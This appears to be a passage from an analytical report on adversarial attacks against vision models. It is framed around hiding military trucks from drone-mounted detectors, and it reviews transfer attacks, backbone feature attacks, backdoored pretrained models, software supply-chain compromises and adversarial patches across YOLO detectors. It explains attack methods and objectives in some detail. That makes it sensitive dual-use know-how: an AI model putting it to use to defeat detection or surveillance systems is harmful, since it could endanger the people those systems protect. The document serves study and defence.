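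A small convolutional network stood in for the defender's system. It was trained on CIFAR-10, a set of about 60,000 photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as trucks, ships and dogs, and it classified 73% of unaltered images correctly. The attacker then built a surrogate network with whatever knowledge the scenario allowed, used the one-step fast gradient sign method to alter 10,000 images that the defender's network had not been trained on, and tested them on that network.

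| What the attacker knew | Fall in accuracy (points) | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, including the weights | 65 | 8% |
| Training data and design | 63 | 10% |
| Training data only | 57 | 16% |
| Design only | 58 | 15% |
| Neither | 55 | 18% |

Attackers with no inside knowledge still did about 85% as much damage as a white-box attack. Knowing only the network's design added 3 points, knowing only the training data added 2, and knowing both added 8. Zhang and colleagues give no margins of error, so the one-point difference between design and data is not evidence that either helps more.

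The researchers suspected the black-box result might be a quirk, so they blurred the attacker's training images to imitate a different camera. The defender's accuracy under attack rose only from 18% to 20%.

These figures are probably a poor guide to attacks on a drone. The attacker in the last row used different training data from the defender, but those data also seem to have come from CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in a note that CIFAR-10 is so uniform that the attacker may have trained a model very similar to the defender's. An opponent who trains a model on photographs of its own trucks taken from the ground would not get such a close match.

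The wrong guess about the design was also close to correct. The report describes it as 32 hidden layers instead of 64, but a note says the defender's network had only three layers, so the numbers probably refer to the width of the layers. Either way, both sides used the same kind of network. The difference between a convolutional network and a transformer mattered much more in the tests by Wang and colleagues.

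The choice of attack also narrowed the differences between the white-box and black-box results. A one-step attack is weaker against the surrogate than an attack with more steps, but it loses less of its effect when transferred to another network. In Wang and colleagues' results, it did slightly better on VGG-16 than on the network it was made on. If RAND had used a plain ten-step attack, the white-box figure would probably have been higher and the black-box figure lower.

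RAND's table omits the most important scenario for an adversary who has downloaded a public model, in which the attacker has the weights from which the defender started. Every surrogate below the top row learned its weights separately, so the attacker had either all the defender's final weights or none of them. The table therefore doesn't measure how much a shared backbone helps an attacker.

### Averages and single attempts

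RAND's figures, like nearly all published transfer rates, are averages over thousands of images. Katzir and Elovici object that an average is of no use to many attackers. Their example is a person who alters their face to get past an airport's recognition system and can test the disguise only on a system at home. This person needs to know whether that particular disguise will fool the airport's system. Even an 80% chance of success is unacceptable to them, because it leaves a 20% chance of arrest.

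According to Katzir and Elovici, an attacker cannot know whether an adversarial example made on one network will fool another. An adversarial example fools a network if the change to the image moves it across a decision boundary, a surface that separates one class from another. Training fixes these boundaries firmly where there are plenty of examples. Elsewhere, their position depends partly on the random numbers used to start training, which the attacker cannot access.

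Katzir and Elovici tested this with an attacker who had everything except the target's weights. They trained one surrogate network to read handwritten digits, then trained 100 targets with the same design and data, which differed only in their random starting weights. From 1,000 images they made 100,000 adversarial examples. On average, an example fooled 8% of the targets. When they repeated the test on CIFAR-10 with a larger network, the average was 36%. In both cases the rate depended heavily on the image. A few images were easy to turn into successful attacks, while many hardly ever worked.

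They next trained two surrogates that again differed only in their starting weights, and ran the same attack on both to get two versions of each adversarial example. The two versions had the same result on a given target 80% of the time, but this figure includes many examples that never fooled any target. Without those, agreement fell to 27%. Finally, they tried the digit examples on random forests, which classify by the vote of many decision trees. The average success rate was 74% against forests, compared with 8% against networks, but an example's success rate against networks correlated only weakly (0.24) with its success rate against forests.

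The study's weakest point is its choice of attack, which produces examples that lie just across the surrogate's boundary, so a slight shift in the target's boundary is enough to make them fail. Demontis and colleagues note that attacks that make the surrogate confidently wrong are more likely to transfer, and a sensible attacker would use those. The study also used small images, and again no two networks shared pretrained weights.

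The reported results also suggest that an attacker may be able to do better than the conclusion implies. On CIFAR-10, individual examples had a mean success rate of 0.36, with a standard deviation of 0.45. The largest standard deviation possible with that mean is 0.48, which would require every example to fool either all the targets or none. If the 0.45 figure is right, most examples came close to one of these extremes. An attacker who knew the design and the data could train a few copies, try each example on them, and keep only those that fooled every copy. But Katzir and Elovici also write that perfect transfer was extremely rare, which is hard to reconcile with such a wide spread. At best, testing on copies would improve the attacker's odds without guaranteeing success, and it helps only if the copies resemble the target.

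Attacks can have a high average success rate and still be hard to predict individually. If 60 of 100 patterns fool the drone's network every time and the other 40 never do, the average success rate is 60%, and an attacker who can't tell the two groups apart has a 60% chance with whichever pattern they choose. The average would be the same if every pattern worked six times in ten. In both cases, the attacker can't be sure that the truck will get through.

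How much a published transfer rate matters in practice depends on what the attacker needs to achieve. Suppose that each of five trucks carries a different pattern, that each pattern has a 40% chance of hiding its truck, and that the outcomes are independent. There is a 92% chance that at least one truck escapes notice, but only a 1% chance that all five do. A commander who has to hide the whole convoy therefore needs a far better attack than one who only needs to get a single vehicle through.

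Whether an unreliable attack is useful also depends on what the attacker would have done without it. Katzir and Elovici conclude that transfer is not much of a threat to real systems, but their argument covers only attackers who have a lot to lose by trying and failing. The person at the airport would have stayed at home without the disguise. Many trucks in a war have to drive whether or not anything hides them, and if the paint fails, the drone detects a truck it would have detected anyway. For that driver, a 40% chance of being hidden is worth the price of the paint. The paint becomes dangerous when a commander relies on it and sends a convoy down a road he would otherwise have avoided.

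## Does fine-tuning remove the weaknesses of a shared backbone?

In the truck example, the opponent has the public model that the army started from but not the fine-tuned model on the drone. RAND didn't test this case. How much the opponent can learn about the drone's model from the public one depends on which weights the army changed.

### When the backbone stays frozen

If the army froze the backbone and trained only the head, the drone turns each image into the same features as the opponent's copy does. The opponent can therefore use its copy to see how a change to the image would alter the features on the drone, although the opponent doesn't know what the head does with them.

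Suppose the backbone produces two features. The head multiplies each by a weight, adds the results, and reports a truck if the total is above zero. An unaltered truck has the features (2, 1), and the opponent has found a change to the image that moves them to (−1, 1). A head with the weights (1, 0.5) gives the unaltered truck a score of 2.5 and the altered one a score of −0.5, so the drone misses it. A head with the weights (0.5, 1) gives scores of 2 and 0.5, so it still finds the truck, because it relies mostly on the second feature, which the attack did not change.

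Since the opponent can't see the head, its best option is to turn the features as far as possible from their original direction. If it could reverse them completely, to (−2, −1), every head of this simple kind that used to find the truck would miss it, whatever its weights. Arakelyan and colleagues built their "backbone attack" on this idea. The attack measures the cosine between the features of the original image and those of the altered one, which is 1 when they point the same way and −1 when they are opposite, and uses projected gradient descent to lower it. In the example, moving from (2, 1) to (−1, 1) lowers the cosine from 1 to about −0.32.

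The attack starts from a small random change to the image because the cosine similarity is at its maximum for the original image, where its gradient is zero. The attacker doesn't need the image's label, a list of the army's classes or access to the drone.

An attack aimed at one task is less useful to an attacker who doesn't know which head the system uses. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (2025) illustrates this with DINOv2, a large public backbone from Meta, and two simple heads trained on top of it, one that names the object in a picture and one that outlines it. In six example images, attacks computed against the outlining head left the name correct in three, and attacks computed against the naming head hardly changed the outlines. Attacks on the backbone's features damaged both outputs. Six images are weak evidence, but they fit the arithmetic above.

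### When training changes the backbone too

If the army trains every layer, the drone's features drift away from those on the opponent's copy. The unaltered truck might then have the features (2.4, 1.2), and the altered one (0.6, 1.4). The head that failed before, with the weights (1, 0.5), would score the unaltered truck at 3.0 and the altered one at 1.3. It would still find the altered truck, although the attack removes more than half of the score.

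However, ordinary fine-tuning does not target the weakness. The army's photographs show unaltered trucks, and training changes the weights only to lower the loss on those photographs. If relying on a fragile texture helps the model recognise trucks, training will preserve that reliance. The weakness disappears only if training happens to change the weights behind it enough.

An attacker can allow for the changes that fine-tuning makes to a model by moving an image's features further. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* that fine-tuning moves the boundaries between classes, so an image pushed just outside its class may end up back inside it. They therefore trained a second network to generate a single pattern, used on every image, that moves the features a long way and also changes the fine texture, on which vision networks rely heavily.

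One study tested an adversarial pattern on backbones from 14 pretraining methods, all with the same small convolutional design. One version of the pattern, a patch covering 3% of the image, had an average success rate between 91% and 95% for every method against tasks built on ImageNet backbones. A faint perturbation over the whole image had a success rate between 67% and 83%. The tasks included recognising traffic signs, and the attacker had no pictures from most of them.

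Zhou and colleagues then fully fine-tuned backbones from one of the 14 methods and found that the attack still worked well. It also still worked after pruning, which deletes some of a network's weights so that it can run on a small computer such as a drone's, even when up to 70% of the weights were deleted. But the patch was digital and appeared in the same corner of every image, and the target models only had to classify or retrieve whole images.

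### The experiment with 352 models

The much larger comparison by Arakelyan and colleagues appeared in January 2025. They took 21 public backbones, including old convolutional networks and small vision transformers, all pretrained without human labels on tasks such as restoring the colour of grey photographs or reassembling pictures cut up like jigsaws. They fine-tuned the backbones on four datasets: CIFAR-10, the 100-class CIFAR-100, photographs of pets and photographs of flowers. They used four methods of tuning, adding either one or three new final layers and training either those layers alone or all the weights.

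This gave 352 models. Each served as the target in turn, with the other models from the same backbone as surrogates. The paper reports about 20,000 comparisons. With roughly 16 models per backbone, there are only about 5,000 surrogate-target pairs, so the total must include several attacks on each pair.

When the target had a frozen backbone and new final layers, attacks made on surrogate models worked nearly as well as white-box attacks. They worked substantially less well when the developer had trained all the weights, and knowing more about the training hardly helped. Not knowing the mode of tuning reduced the attacks' success the most, followed by not knowing the dataset. Not knowing the number of final layers mattered least.

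The backbone attack, which used only the public file, did better than almost all the surrogates, and Arakelyan and colleagues describe it as highly effective whichever way the target was tuned. They also write that it beats a "strong" query-based attack. But they allowed that attack only 10 queries per image, at most a hundredth of what such methods need by their own account, so beating it is not much of an achievement. The comparison with white-box attacks is more informative, but they present it in charts, as they do the breakdown by tuning method. They give exact transfer success rates only by backbone and dataset:

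| Dataset | Lowest of the 21 backbones | Median | Highest | Error rate of pure guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 47.7% | 56.3% | 89.9% | 90% |
| CIFAR-100 | 64.4% | 78.3% | 99.0% | 99% |
| Oxford Pets | 44.1% | 47.3% | 50.1% | 97% |
| Oxford Flowers | 24.9% | 27.0% | 49.8% | 99% |

These rates include the targets' errors on clean images, and the table doesn't show how many there were. The highest rates for both CIFAR datasets come from backbones pretrained to restore colour. The models built on them did no better than guessing, either because the attack was very effective or because some of them had never learned the task. Three of these backbones, with two different designs, also have an identical rate of 24.91% on flowers, probably because of something other than the attack.

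The lower success rates on pets and flowers may mean that attacks transfer less well to specialised subjects, as Arakelyan and colleagues suggest. They may also reflect different rates of error on unaltered images, since CIFAR-100 requires a network to distinguish 100 classes in tiny pictures. At the typical success rates, an attack on an army's model for one narrow subject, such as trucks seen from above, would be far from certain to succeed.

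### Are the backbone's weights worth everything else?

Arakelyan and colleagues also make the stronger claim that knowing the backbone's weights is as useful to an attacker as knowing everything else about the target. To test this, they trained two sets of models from one ResNet-50 backbone, with the same datasets and tuning methods. The sets differed only in how many images the training processed at a time. One set served as the targets, and the other as surrogates for an attacker who knows everything about the target except its final weights. On average, the backbone attack did at least as well as attacks developed on the surrogates.

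But the near-twins had also started from the same public backbone, so both attackers had it. The test shows that an attacker who already has the backbone gains little from also learning the army's dataset and training method, but it doesn't measure how much the backbone itself helps.

The two attackers also used different methods, with one targeting the features and the other targeting a surrogate's final output. An attacker with a near-twin could target the twin's features instead, and might do better than either.

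To find out what shared weights add, a researcher has to keep the design the same and change only the starting weights. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, had already done this on a small scale. They trained a five-layer network on one collection of handwritten digits, attacked it with the one-step method, and tried the altered images on networks of the same design that read digits from another collection. With a change of about 16 on the 0-to-255 scale, the results were:

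| How the target started | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| From random weights | Above 80% |
| From an ancestor it shared with the surrogate, trained on house numbers | 70.6% |
| From the surrogate's own weights | 17.5% |

The researchers attacked only images that the target had classified correctly, so the attack caused the errors. The design was the same throughout, so the difference between 80% and 17.5% came from the inherited weights, including whatever they had learned from the first dataset. This is the clearest evidence that sharing weights adds a great deal to the danger of sharing a design, but it comes from small images of digits and a very small network.

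The middle row corresponds to an opponent who downloads the army's starting file and fine-tunes it on their own pictures before making the attack. Here, this was much less effective than attacking the target's direct parent. Two networks fine-tuned from a common ancestor may differ more from each other than either does from the ancestor. The results of Arakelyan and colleagues are consistent with this, since the untouched backbone was a better basis for attacks than almost all the tuned surrogates.

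In the same experiment, the attack from the parent did more damage than a one-step white-box attack on the target. The formula in the previous section doesn't allow this, because a cosine is never greater than 1, so the linear approximation must have broken down over a step of that length. When Zhang and colleagues attacked the networks directly, fine-tuned networks held up much better than networks trained from scratch, in one case keeping 85.0% accuracy compared with 50.9%. A developer who tested only direct attacks would conclude that the public weights had made the system safer, and would miss the weakness to attacks from the parent.

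### Training all the weights or only a few

Large backbones are expensive to retrain, so many developers now freeze them and train small additions. LoRA adds small trainable corrections to a transformer's attention layers, and AdaptFormer adds small modules beside other layers. In *Downstream Transfer Attack*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared both methods with full fine-tuning on ten datasets, using public vision transformers pretrained in three different ways.

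A vision transformer cuts an image into squares and computes a separate list of features for each. The attack lowers the average cosine between the original and altered lists, much like the backbone attack, but it also searches for the most vulnerable layers. It starts with the first layer. If that doesn't change the features enough, it tries every layer from a third of the way up, picks the four whose features changed most, and starts again on those. The best layers to attack were at the start of the network for MAE, which learns by filling in hidden parts of pictures; in the middle for DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2; and at the end for AugReg, which learns from labelled photographs.

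Every row of the table except the last gives the average success rate over the ten datasets, with each pixel changed by at most 10. The last row gives the rate for DINO on photographs of house numbers alone.

| Backbone | All weights trained | LoRA | AdaptFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AugReg | 96.4% | 95.8% | 95.2% |
| MAE | 94.8% | 95.6% | 94.9% |
| DINO | 88.1% | 94.3% | 95.9% |
| DINO, house numbers only | 37.1% | 78.0% | 90.3% |

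Most of these attacks succeeded whatever the developer had done. Zheng and colleagues conclude that LoRA and AdaptFormer leave a model more vulnerable than full fine-tuning does. This is plausible because both methods keep the original weights in place, but in the main results it is true only of DINO. For AugReg, full fine-tuning leaves the model more vulnerable, and for MAE there is hardly any difference. Even for DINO, two of the ten datasets, house numbers and CIFAR-10, account for about nine-tenths of the gap between full fine-tuning and LoRA. Full fine-tuning can remove much of the inherited weakness, as it did for the house numbers, but a developer can't count on it.

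The choice of attack mattered more than the choice of tuning. An earlier attack called PAP did as well as the new attack on MAE, but against the fully trained DINO models it succeeded only 23% of the time on average. PAP uses a single pattern for all images and concentrates on the first layers, which suits MAE but not DINO. A developer who tested a DINO-based model with PAP in 2022 would have thought it fairly safe, but two years later a better attack succeeded 88% of the time.

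The results also bear on Katzir and Elovici's objection that an attacker can't tell in advance whether an attack will transfer. Zheng and colleagues found that the further an attack moved the features on the public backbone, the more often it fooled the fine-tuned models. An opponent can measure that movement without access to the target model. But Zheng and colleagues showed this relationship only for averages over many images, and an opponent trying to hide one truck would need it to hold for each image.

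Researchers have since extended this kind of attack to other large backbones. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (2025) introduces an attack on the attention mechanism of CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. The attacker does not need to know what task the user will later train CLIP to do. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (February 2026) assumes that attackers can make images that still work as attacks after a model is fine-tuned. That assumption is prudent for a paper about defence, but it is not further evidence that the attacks work.

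### Does the same happen to detectors?

Nearly all these experiments test classifiers, but a drone needs a detector. In one of the few measurements on detectors, Zheng and colleagues used an MAE backbone to create adversarial images and tested them on ViTDet, a transformer-based detector fine-tuned from that backbone on COCO. The detector's mAP fell from 51.5 to 35.6. Even at the loosest overlap threshold, the score fell from 72.1 to 53.9, so the attack caused more than small errors in box position.

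This is a serious loss, but the detector kept more than two-thirds of its mAP, whereas the white-box attacks described earlier cut other detectors' mAP to below 1. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because Zheng and colleagues altered only a 448-by-448-pixel region in the top left corner, which left objects elsewhere in larger images mostly untouched. On the related task of labelling every pixel of an image, an attack on a slightly larger region cut the score from 48.1 to 15.5.

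The army's detector would probably be closer to the public model it was built from than ViTDet was. ViTDet reused only a public backbone and was trained on COCO to detect objects. Fine-tuning a finished YOLO model also keeps the neck and most of the head, and uses far fewer images. This suggests that an attack developed on the public YOLO model should transfer better than the attack on ViTDet did. None of the studies discussed here tested this, and YOLO's mostly convolutional design may behave differently.

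### What weakens the inheritance

An attack made on the parent model works best against the fine-tuned model when their tasks are similar. Zhang and colleagues trained two networks to read the same handwritten digits. One started from weights trained on other handwritten digits, and the other from weights trained on house numbers, with equal amounts of data. The network with the more similar parent was more accurate and resisted white-box attacks better, but it was also easier to fool with attacks made on its parent.

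In another of their tests, a shared ancestor didn't help the attacker at all. The ancestor was trained on plain handwritten digits, while the surrogate and the target both classified digits on coloured backgrounds. Zhang and colleagues suspect this difference was the reason. The low rate for fully tuned DINO models on house numbers also fits this explanation, since ImageNet consists mainly of photographs of objects and animals.

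How much the truck-spotting drone inherits from the public model therefore depends largely on how closely the army's pictures resemble COCO. Ultralytics adds to this effect by advising users to freeze most of the backbone when their dataset is small and resembles COCO. An army that follows this advice will inherit the most when it uses ordinary cameras at moderate distances.

More training should also help the defender, because it gives the weights more opportunity to change, but there is little evidence for this. Zhang and colleagues varied the number of training images for the target from 50 to 500, but measured only white-box attacks. Zhang's, Arakelyan's and Zheng's groups did not report how attack success changes with longer fine-tuning. An army with a few thousand photographs may not be able to train for long anyway, because a network starts to memorise pictures it sees too often.

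Larger backbones may be harder to attack this way. When Zheng and colleagues compared three sizes of AugReg transformer, the attack's average success rate across four datasets fell from 93% for the smallest to 75% for the largest. But the figures for the middle size don't match those in their main results, so the trend needs confirming. Even if it is real, it doesn't help small drones, which can run only small networks.

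### Weaknesses that someone planted

All the weaknesses so far arose by accident, but an adversary can also plant one by publishing a sabotaged model or tampering with one that others download. A network with a backdoor behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in the image. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025), a review from the US government's Sandia National Laboratories, describes the classic example. In 2017, Gu and colleagues trained a sign-reading network to mistake a stop sign for a speed-limit sign whenever the stop sign had a small yellow square on it. They called such networks BadNets.

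A backdoor can survive fine-tuning because the new training images don't contain the trigger. Suppose the sabotaged backbone has a third feature, which is 0 for ordinary images and 10 when the yellow square is present. This feature is 0 throughout the army's training, so the weights that multiply it have no effect on the loss. Their gradient is therefore zero, and gradient updates don't change them. Gu and colleagues found that the trigger still did harm after they retrained a network for American signs to read Swedish ones.

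A new head makes the saboteur's job harder, because it starts with random weights and the trigger might push its answer in any direction. Later researchers found ways around this. In 2019 work on "latent" backdoors, the attacker ties the trigger to the features of a class that the public model doesn't yet have, and the backdoor becomes active when a user adds that class. *BadEncoder*, from 2021, trains a backbone to give any image with the trigger almost the same features as a reference picture. If that picture were an empty road, a head trained on the frozen backbone would classify a truck with the trigger as an empty road. Training all the layers on very different images would probably weaken a backdoor, as it weakens natural flaws, but the saboteur can prepare for this.

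An adversary can look for a natural weakness in any public model without access to the developer or the publisher. To use a backdoor, it has to get the sabotaged file to the army before training starts, but it gets a simple, secret trigger that it can design for paint or a printed sheet. Training from scratch on clean data removes a backdoor hidden in the weights, though this may not remove a natural weakness.

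Hidden behaviour can also stay inactive until a model is compressed. Smith and Ingram cite research, including some on object detectors, in which rounding the weights to fewer digits triggers the behaviour. If an army tested the full-sized network and then compressed it for a drone, its tests would miss the fault.

Attackers have already reached users of open detectors through the software around the models. In December 2024, someone compromised the build process for Ultralytics' software package and put a cryptocurrency miner into several official releases. The miner then ran on the machines of developers who installed them. The incident showed that a popular open detector's normal distribution channel could deliver hostile code to many users at once. The known payload did not change the models' weights, so this was not a case of a backdoored detector.

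Smith and Ingram recount a similar, earlier case from late 2022, when attackers published a package with the same name as a component of PyTorch, a machine-learning framework, and used it to collect user names and private files. In early 2024, researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. The files exploited a storage format that can run code when a user opens the model. Such code on an army developer's computer could copy the finished detector, and the opponent could then attack the drone's own weights. Smith and Ingram think attacking the software is often more practical than computing adversarial images, if the attacker can gain access.

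## How well do attacks carry from one open detector to another?

An opponent who doesn't know which open detector an army started from has to design a pattern against one detector and hope it works on others. Researchers have tested this mostly with digital images of everyday scenes, which avoids the difficulties of aerial and infrared cameras and of printed patterns. Even in these easy conditions, a pattern made on one detector may leave another finding almost nothing or may barely affect it.

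### Why detectors are harder to attack than classifiers

An attacker has only one answer per image to change in a classifier, but a detector starts with thousands of possible answers. A recent YOLO model typically divides a 640-by-640-pixel image into grids of 80 by 80, 40 by 40 and 20 by 20 cells and proposes a box for each cell, 8,400 in all. It then discards every box below a confidence threshold. Several of the remaining boxes may surround the same object, so most detectors also use non-maximum suppression, which keeps the most confident box and deletes others that overlap it heavily.

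Suppose a detector finds three overlapping boxes for a truck, with confidence scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and the threshold is 0.5. The operator sees only the highest-scoring box. If an attack lowers that box's score to 0.3, the second box appears instead. To hide the truck, the attacker has to push all three scores below 0.5, and in a transfer attack they can't see the target detector's scores or threshold.

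A detector can also fail by missing the truck, giving it the wrong class, or drawing boxes around things that aren't there. Zhou and colleagues, whose white-box attack NumbOD was described earlier, point out that an attack may change the class names without moving the boxes. In their tests, a rival attack called LGP cut the mAP of Faster R-CNN to about 1.5 at the loosest overlap threshold, but the boxes stayed on the main objects.

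A transferred attack can cause one kind of failure on the surrogate and another on the target. In *AugTrans*, Pandey, Mi and colleagues (2026) used Faster R-CNN to compute a faint perturbation for a picture of chairs. Faster R-CNN then drew 47 boxes, and its close relative Mask R-CNN drew 52 with wrong labels. Two other detectors found nothing in the same altered picture. Someone hiding a truck wants the detector to find nothing, because dozens of false boxes might alert the operator. Over the whole test, recall (the share of real objects that a detector finds) fell by 70% to 82%, but 62% of the boxes that YOLOv5 still drew were false.

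### 280 patches on 28 detectors

The broadest test of patches comes from Fraunhofer IOSB, a German research institute. In *Network transferability of adversarial patches in real-time object detection*, Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2024) attacked 28 fast detectors, all with their official COCO weights. The detectors came from six groups: YOLOv7, YOLOv8, YOLOv9, YOLOv10, YOLO-NAS and RT-DETR. Only RT-DETR, which uses a transformer to turn features into boxes, is outside the YOLO family.

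The researchers made ten patches for each detector. Each patch began as random noise, which they pasted digitally onto people in INRIA Person, a set of pedestrian photographs. They then adjusted the patch to lower the highest score that the detector gave to any box. Once another box has the highest score, it becomes the next target, which deals with the problem of the three boxes on the truck. They repeated this for 100 passes over the photographs, randomly resizing the patch, changing its colours and rotating it by up to 30 degrees.

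They also penalised abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, which may have helped the patches transfer. *AdvSerial* (Huang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which smooth patterns transferred better because fine detail tends to exploit features peculiar to one model.

In their tests, Bayer and colleagues placed a square patch at the centre of each person. Its sides were three-quarters as long as the shorter side of the person's bounding box, so it would cover 19% of a box 100 pixels wide and 300 high. A patch that large might impair detection just by hiding part of the body, so they also tested squares of random noise and plain grey. On the INRIA test photographs, the noise had a negligible effect, so the losses there must come mainly from the computed patterns. On COCO photographs, noise lowered mAP much more. The computed patches also did more damage on COCO, but some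 of that damage probably came from covering people up.

Unexpectedly, all the networks seemed to be sensitive to grey squares of one shade, halfway between black and white. Developers often fill the gaps between training images with this grey. Bayer and colleagues suspect that the detectors learned to ignore it, but left the question for future work. If they are right, models with different designs and weights can share a weakness because their developers followed the same training recipe.

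Bayer and colleagues measured the drop in mAP for each pair of detectors. Patches did carry across YOLO versions and between different designs, but how well they did so depended heavily on the surrogate, the model used to make the patch. Patches made on YOLOv9 and YOLOv10 lowered mAP the most overall, while those made on YOLO-NAS, RT-DETR and the two smallest YOLOv8 models lowered it far less. Within a version, a larger model was usually a better surrogate than a smaller one. This helps an opponent with a powerful computer, who can make patches on the largest model even if the drone runs the smallest.

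The larger versions of YOLOv9 and YOLOv10 best resisted patches trained on other groups of detectors, but a small drone may not be able to run models that large.

For YOLO-NAS and RT-DETR, most transfer attacks unexpectedly beat the white-box attack. Patches from almost every other group of detectors hurt YOLO-NAS more than its own patches did. The same was true of RT-DETR, although it held up better against patches from YOLOv7 and YOLOv8. An attacker with full access to YOLO-NAS could have used one of the outside patches, so the weak white-box result reflects a poor method of making patches for that design. The poor transfer from RT-DETR to YOLO may also be due to the method rather than to transformers, and a method better suited to RT-DETR might produce patches that transfer well.

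Newer patch tests mostly agree that attacks pass between YOLO versions, but they differ widely on how much damage remains:

- *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* restricts its patches to flat patches of colour, rather like ordinary camouflage. This 2026 paper reports an average loss of about 37% in average precision across different YOLO designs. It measures the loss against the score with an uncomputed reference pattern, so covering people up cannot explain it.
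- *SwitchPatch* (2025) uses patches whose effect depends on their surroundings. In one scenario, attacks made on YOLOv3 succeeded 50.0% of the time on YOLOv5 but only 26.1% on EfficientDet, another convolutional detector. Attacks made on YOLOv5 succeeded 46.9% of the time on YOLOv3 and 30.9% on EfficientDet.
- *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports strong transfer across YOLO versions, and also between YOLO and Faster R-CNN in both directions.
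- *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) tried patches that nobody had computed for these detectors, or for detection at all. They lowered the mAP of YOLOv8, YOLOv9, YOLOv10 and YOLOv11 by only 8% to 9%. YOLOv8, for example, went from 36.7 to 33.4.

The last paper also added ordinary noise to the patched images, which lowered YOLOv8's score to 15.9, and describes the combination as an attack that transfers. But its table for detectors has no figures for noise alone, so the noise may have caused nearly all of the drop.

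### Attacking the features instead of the boxes

A perturbation that raises the loss on a detector's final boxes and classes depends on the surrogate's neck and head, which vary widely between detectors. Backbones vary less, and many detectors use the same one. Ding, Chen and colleagues therefore attack only the backbone's features in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection Using Object-Aware Significant Feature Distortion* (2024), as Arakelyan and colleagues did with classifiers. Their method also uses the fact that a detector's strongest features appear where the object is.

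Let F(x) be one feature of the original image, δ the perturbation, and T a random rotation, resizing and blurring of the altered image. The attacker's aim is to:

**maximise the average of (F(T(x + δ)) − k × F(x))² over all features, with k = 3.**

The multiplier k determines whether the attack raises or lowers the features. If a feature has the value 10 where the truck is and k is 1, the attack compares the altered feature with 10, so lowering it to 5 increases the squared difference as much as raising it to 15. With k at 3, the attack compares the feature with 30. The squared difference starts at 400, rises to 625 if the feature falls to 5, and drops to 225 if the feature rises to 15. Because the attack maximizes this difference, it weakens the features that reveal the truck.

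When the random transformations rotate or enlarge the altered image, the truck's features spread into surrounding areas where the original had almost none. The attack compares the features in those areas with values near zero, so it gains by making them stronger. The detector then responds less to the truck and more to its surroundings.

Ding and colleagues tested this on 2,000 everyday photographs, changing each pixel by at most 5 on the 0-to-255 scale. All the detectors were trained on COCO. The table gives the mAP that remained when Faster R-CNN was the surrogate. The output attack in the third column, TOG, also used simple random resizing.

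| Detector and backbone | No attack | Attack on output | Attack on features, without transformations | Full attack on features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 (white-box) | 62.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| FCOS, ResNet-50 | 58.4 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| DETR, ResNet-50 | 62.3 | 5.8 | 5.5 | 0.4 |
| YOLOv3, Darknet-53 | 52.1 | 17.3 | 30.2 | 4.9 |
| Mask R-CNN, Swin | 65.6 | 25.4 | 40.3 | 7.7 |
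| YOLOX, CSPDarknet | 71.7 | 33.6 | 50.1 | 14.4 |

Without the transformations, the feature attack still severely degraded the two targets with ResNet backbones, but the other three kept more than half of their mAP. With the transformations, every target lost at least four-fifths of its mAP. The transformations therefore make it much less important for an attacker to guess the right kind of backbone.

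The surrogate's backbone has about twice as many layers as a ResNet-50, so the two cannot share a file of weights, yet the attack carried over almost perfectly. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) also reports transfer in both directions between ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, even between detectors and models that outline objects. Inherited weights made most of the difference in the experiment on handwritten digits, but those networks had learned from different collections, while these detectors had all learned from COCO. Shared training data may make shared weights less important.

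Belonging to the YOLO family made little difference in these tests. With YOLOv3 as the surrogate, the output attack reduced both YOLOX and FCOS, which isn't a YOLO model, to 55% of their original mAP. *SwitchPatch* did find that attacks transferred clearly better between YOLOv3 and YOLOv5, so some YOLO models are evidently more alike than others. An opponent would do better to choose a surrogate with the target's backbone than one that only shares its family name.

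Ding and colleagues conclude that attacking features generally transfers better than attacking the output. Their own method transferred better with all four surrogates, leaving the other detectors with an average mAP of 4 to 12, compared with 12 to 37 for the output attack. Other feature attacks were less consistent. The version with k at 1 clearly beat the output attack with only two of the four surrogates. Another, which weakens above-average features and strengthens the rest, left an average mAP of 43.7 when the surrogate had a Swin backbone, compared with 12.3 for the output attack.

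### Between convolutional and transformer detectors

Detectors called "transformers" use the transformer in different places. DETR has an ordinary convolutional backbone followed by a transformer that turns the features into boxes, while Swin is a transformer backbone. Against attacks from a convolutional surrogate, DETR behaved like the other ResNet detectors in the table, and the Swin model was less affected. Ding and colleagues also used the Swin model to make the full feature attack, which reduced the seven detectors with convolutional backbones to scores between 3.2 and 11.3.

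*Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers* (Yahn, Tekin and colleagues, 2025) tested an attack called AFOG on 12 transformer-based detectors, including DETR and a model with more than a billion weights. AFOG learns which parts of an image are most vulnerable and concentrates the perturbation there. In ten steps, it cut the detectors' mAP scores from between 42 and 63 to between 4 and 26. A version designed to make the detectors miss every object left no model with an mAP above 5.1.

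These are all white-box results. They show that transformers aren't safe by design, but they don't measure how well AFOG would transfer to a model the attacker can't access.

Yahn and colleagues compare their attack, AFOG, with published results for transfer attacks. Three methods that use Faster R-CNN as the surrogate reduced DETR's score to between 12.7 and 28.5 and a Swin detector's to between 42.3 and 50.7, which again suggests that changing the backbone hinders transfer more than changing the detector design. AFOG reduced the scores to 4.1 and 7.3. The paper claims an 82.7% improvement over the next strongest attack on Swin, but that attack was developed on a surrogate, so most of the improvement may come from AFOG's white-box access to the target.

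The 2026 attack by Pandey and colleagues does measure transfer. It refines the use of random transformations by adding rotations around the objects and resizing large objects more than small ones. At every step, it averages the direction over ten transformed copies. The surrogate was a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone. The third target, DINO, is a successor to DETR and is unrelated to the DINO backbone in the previous section.

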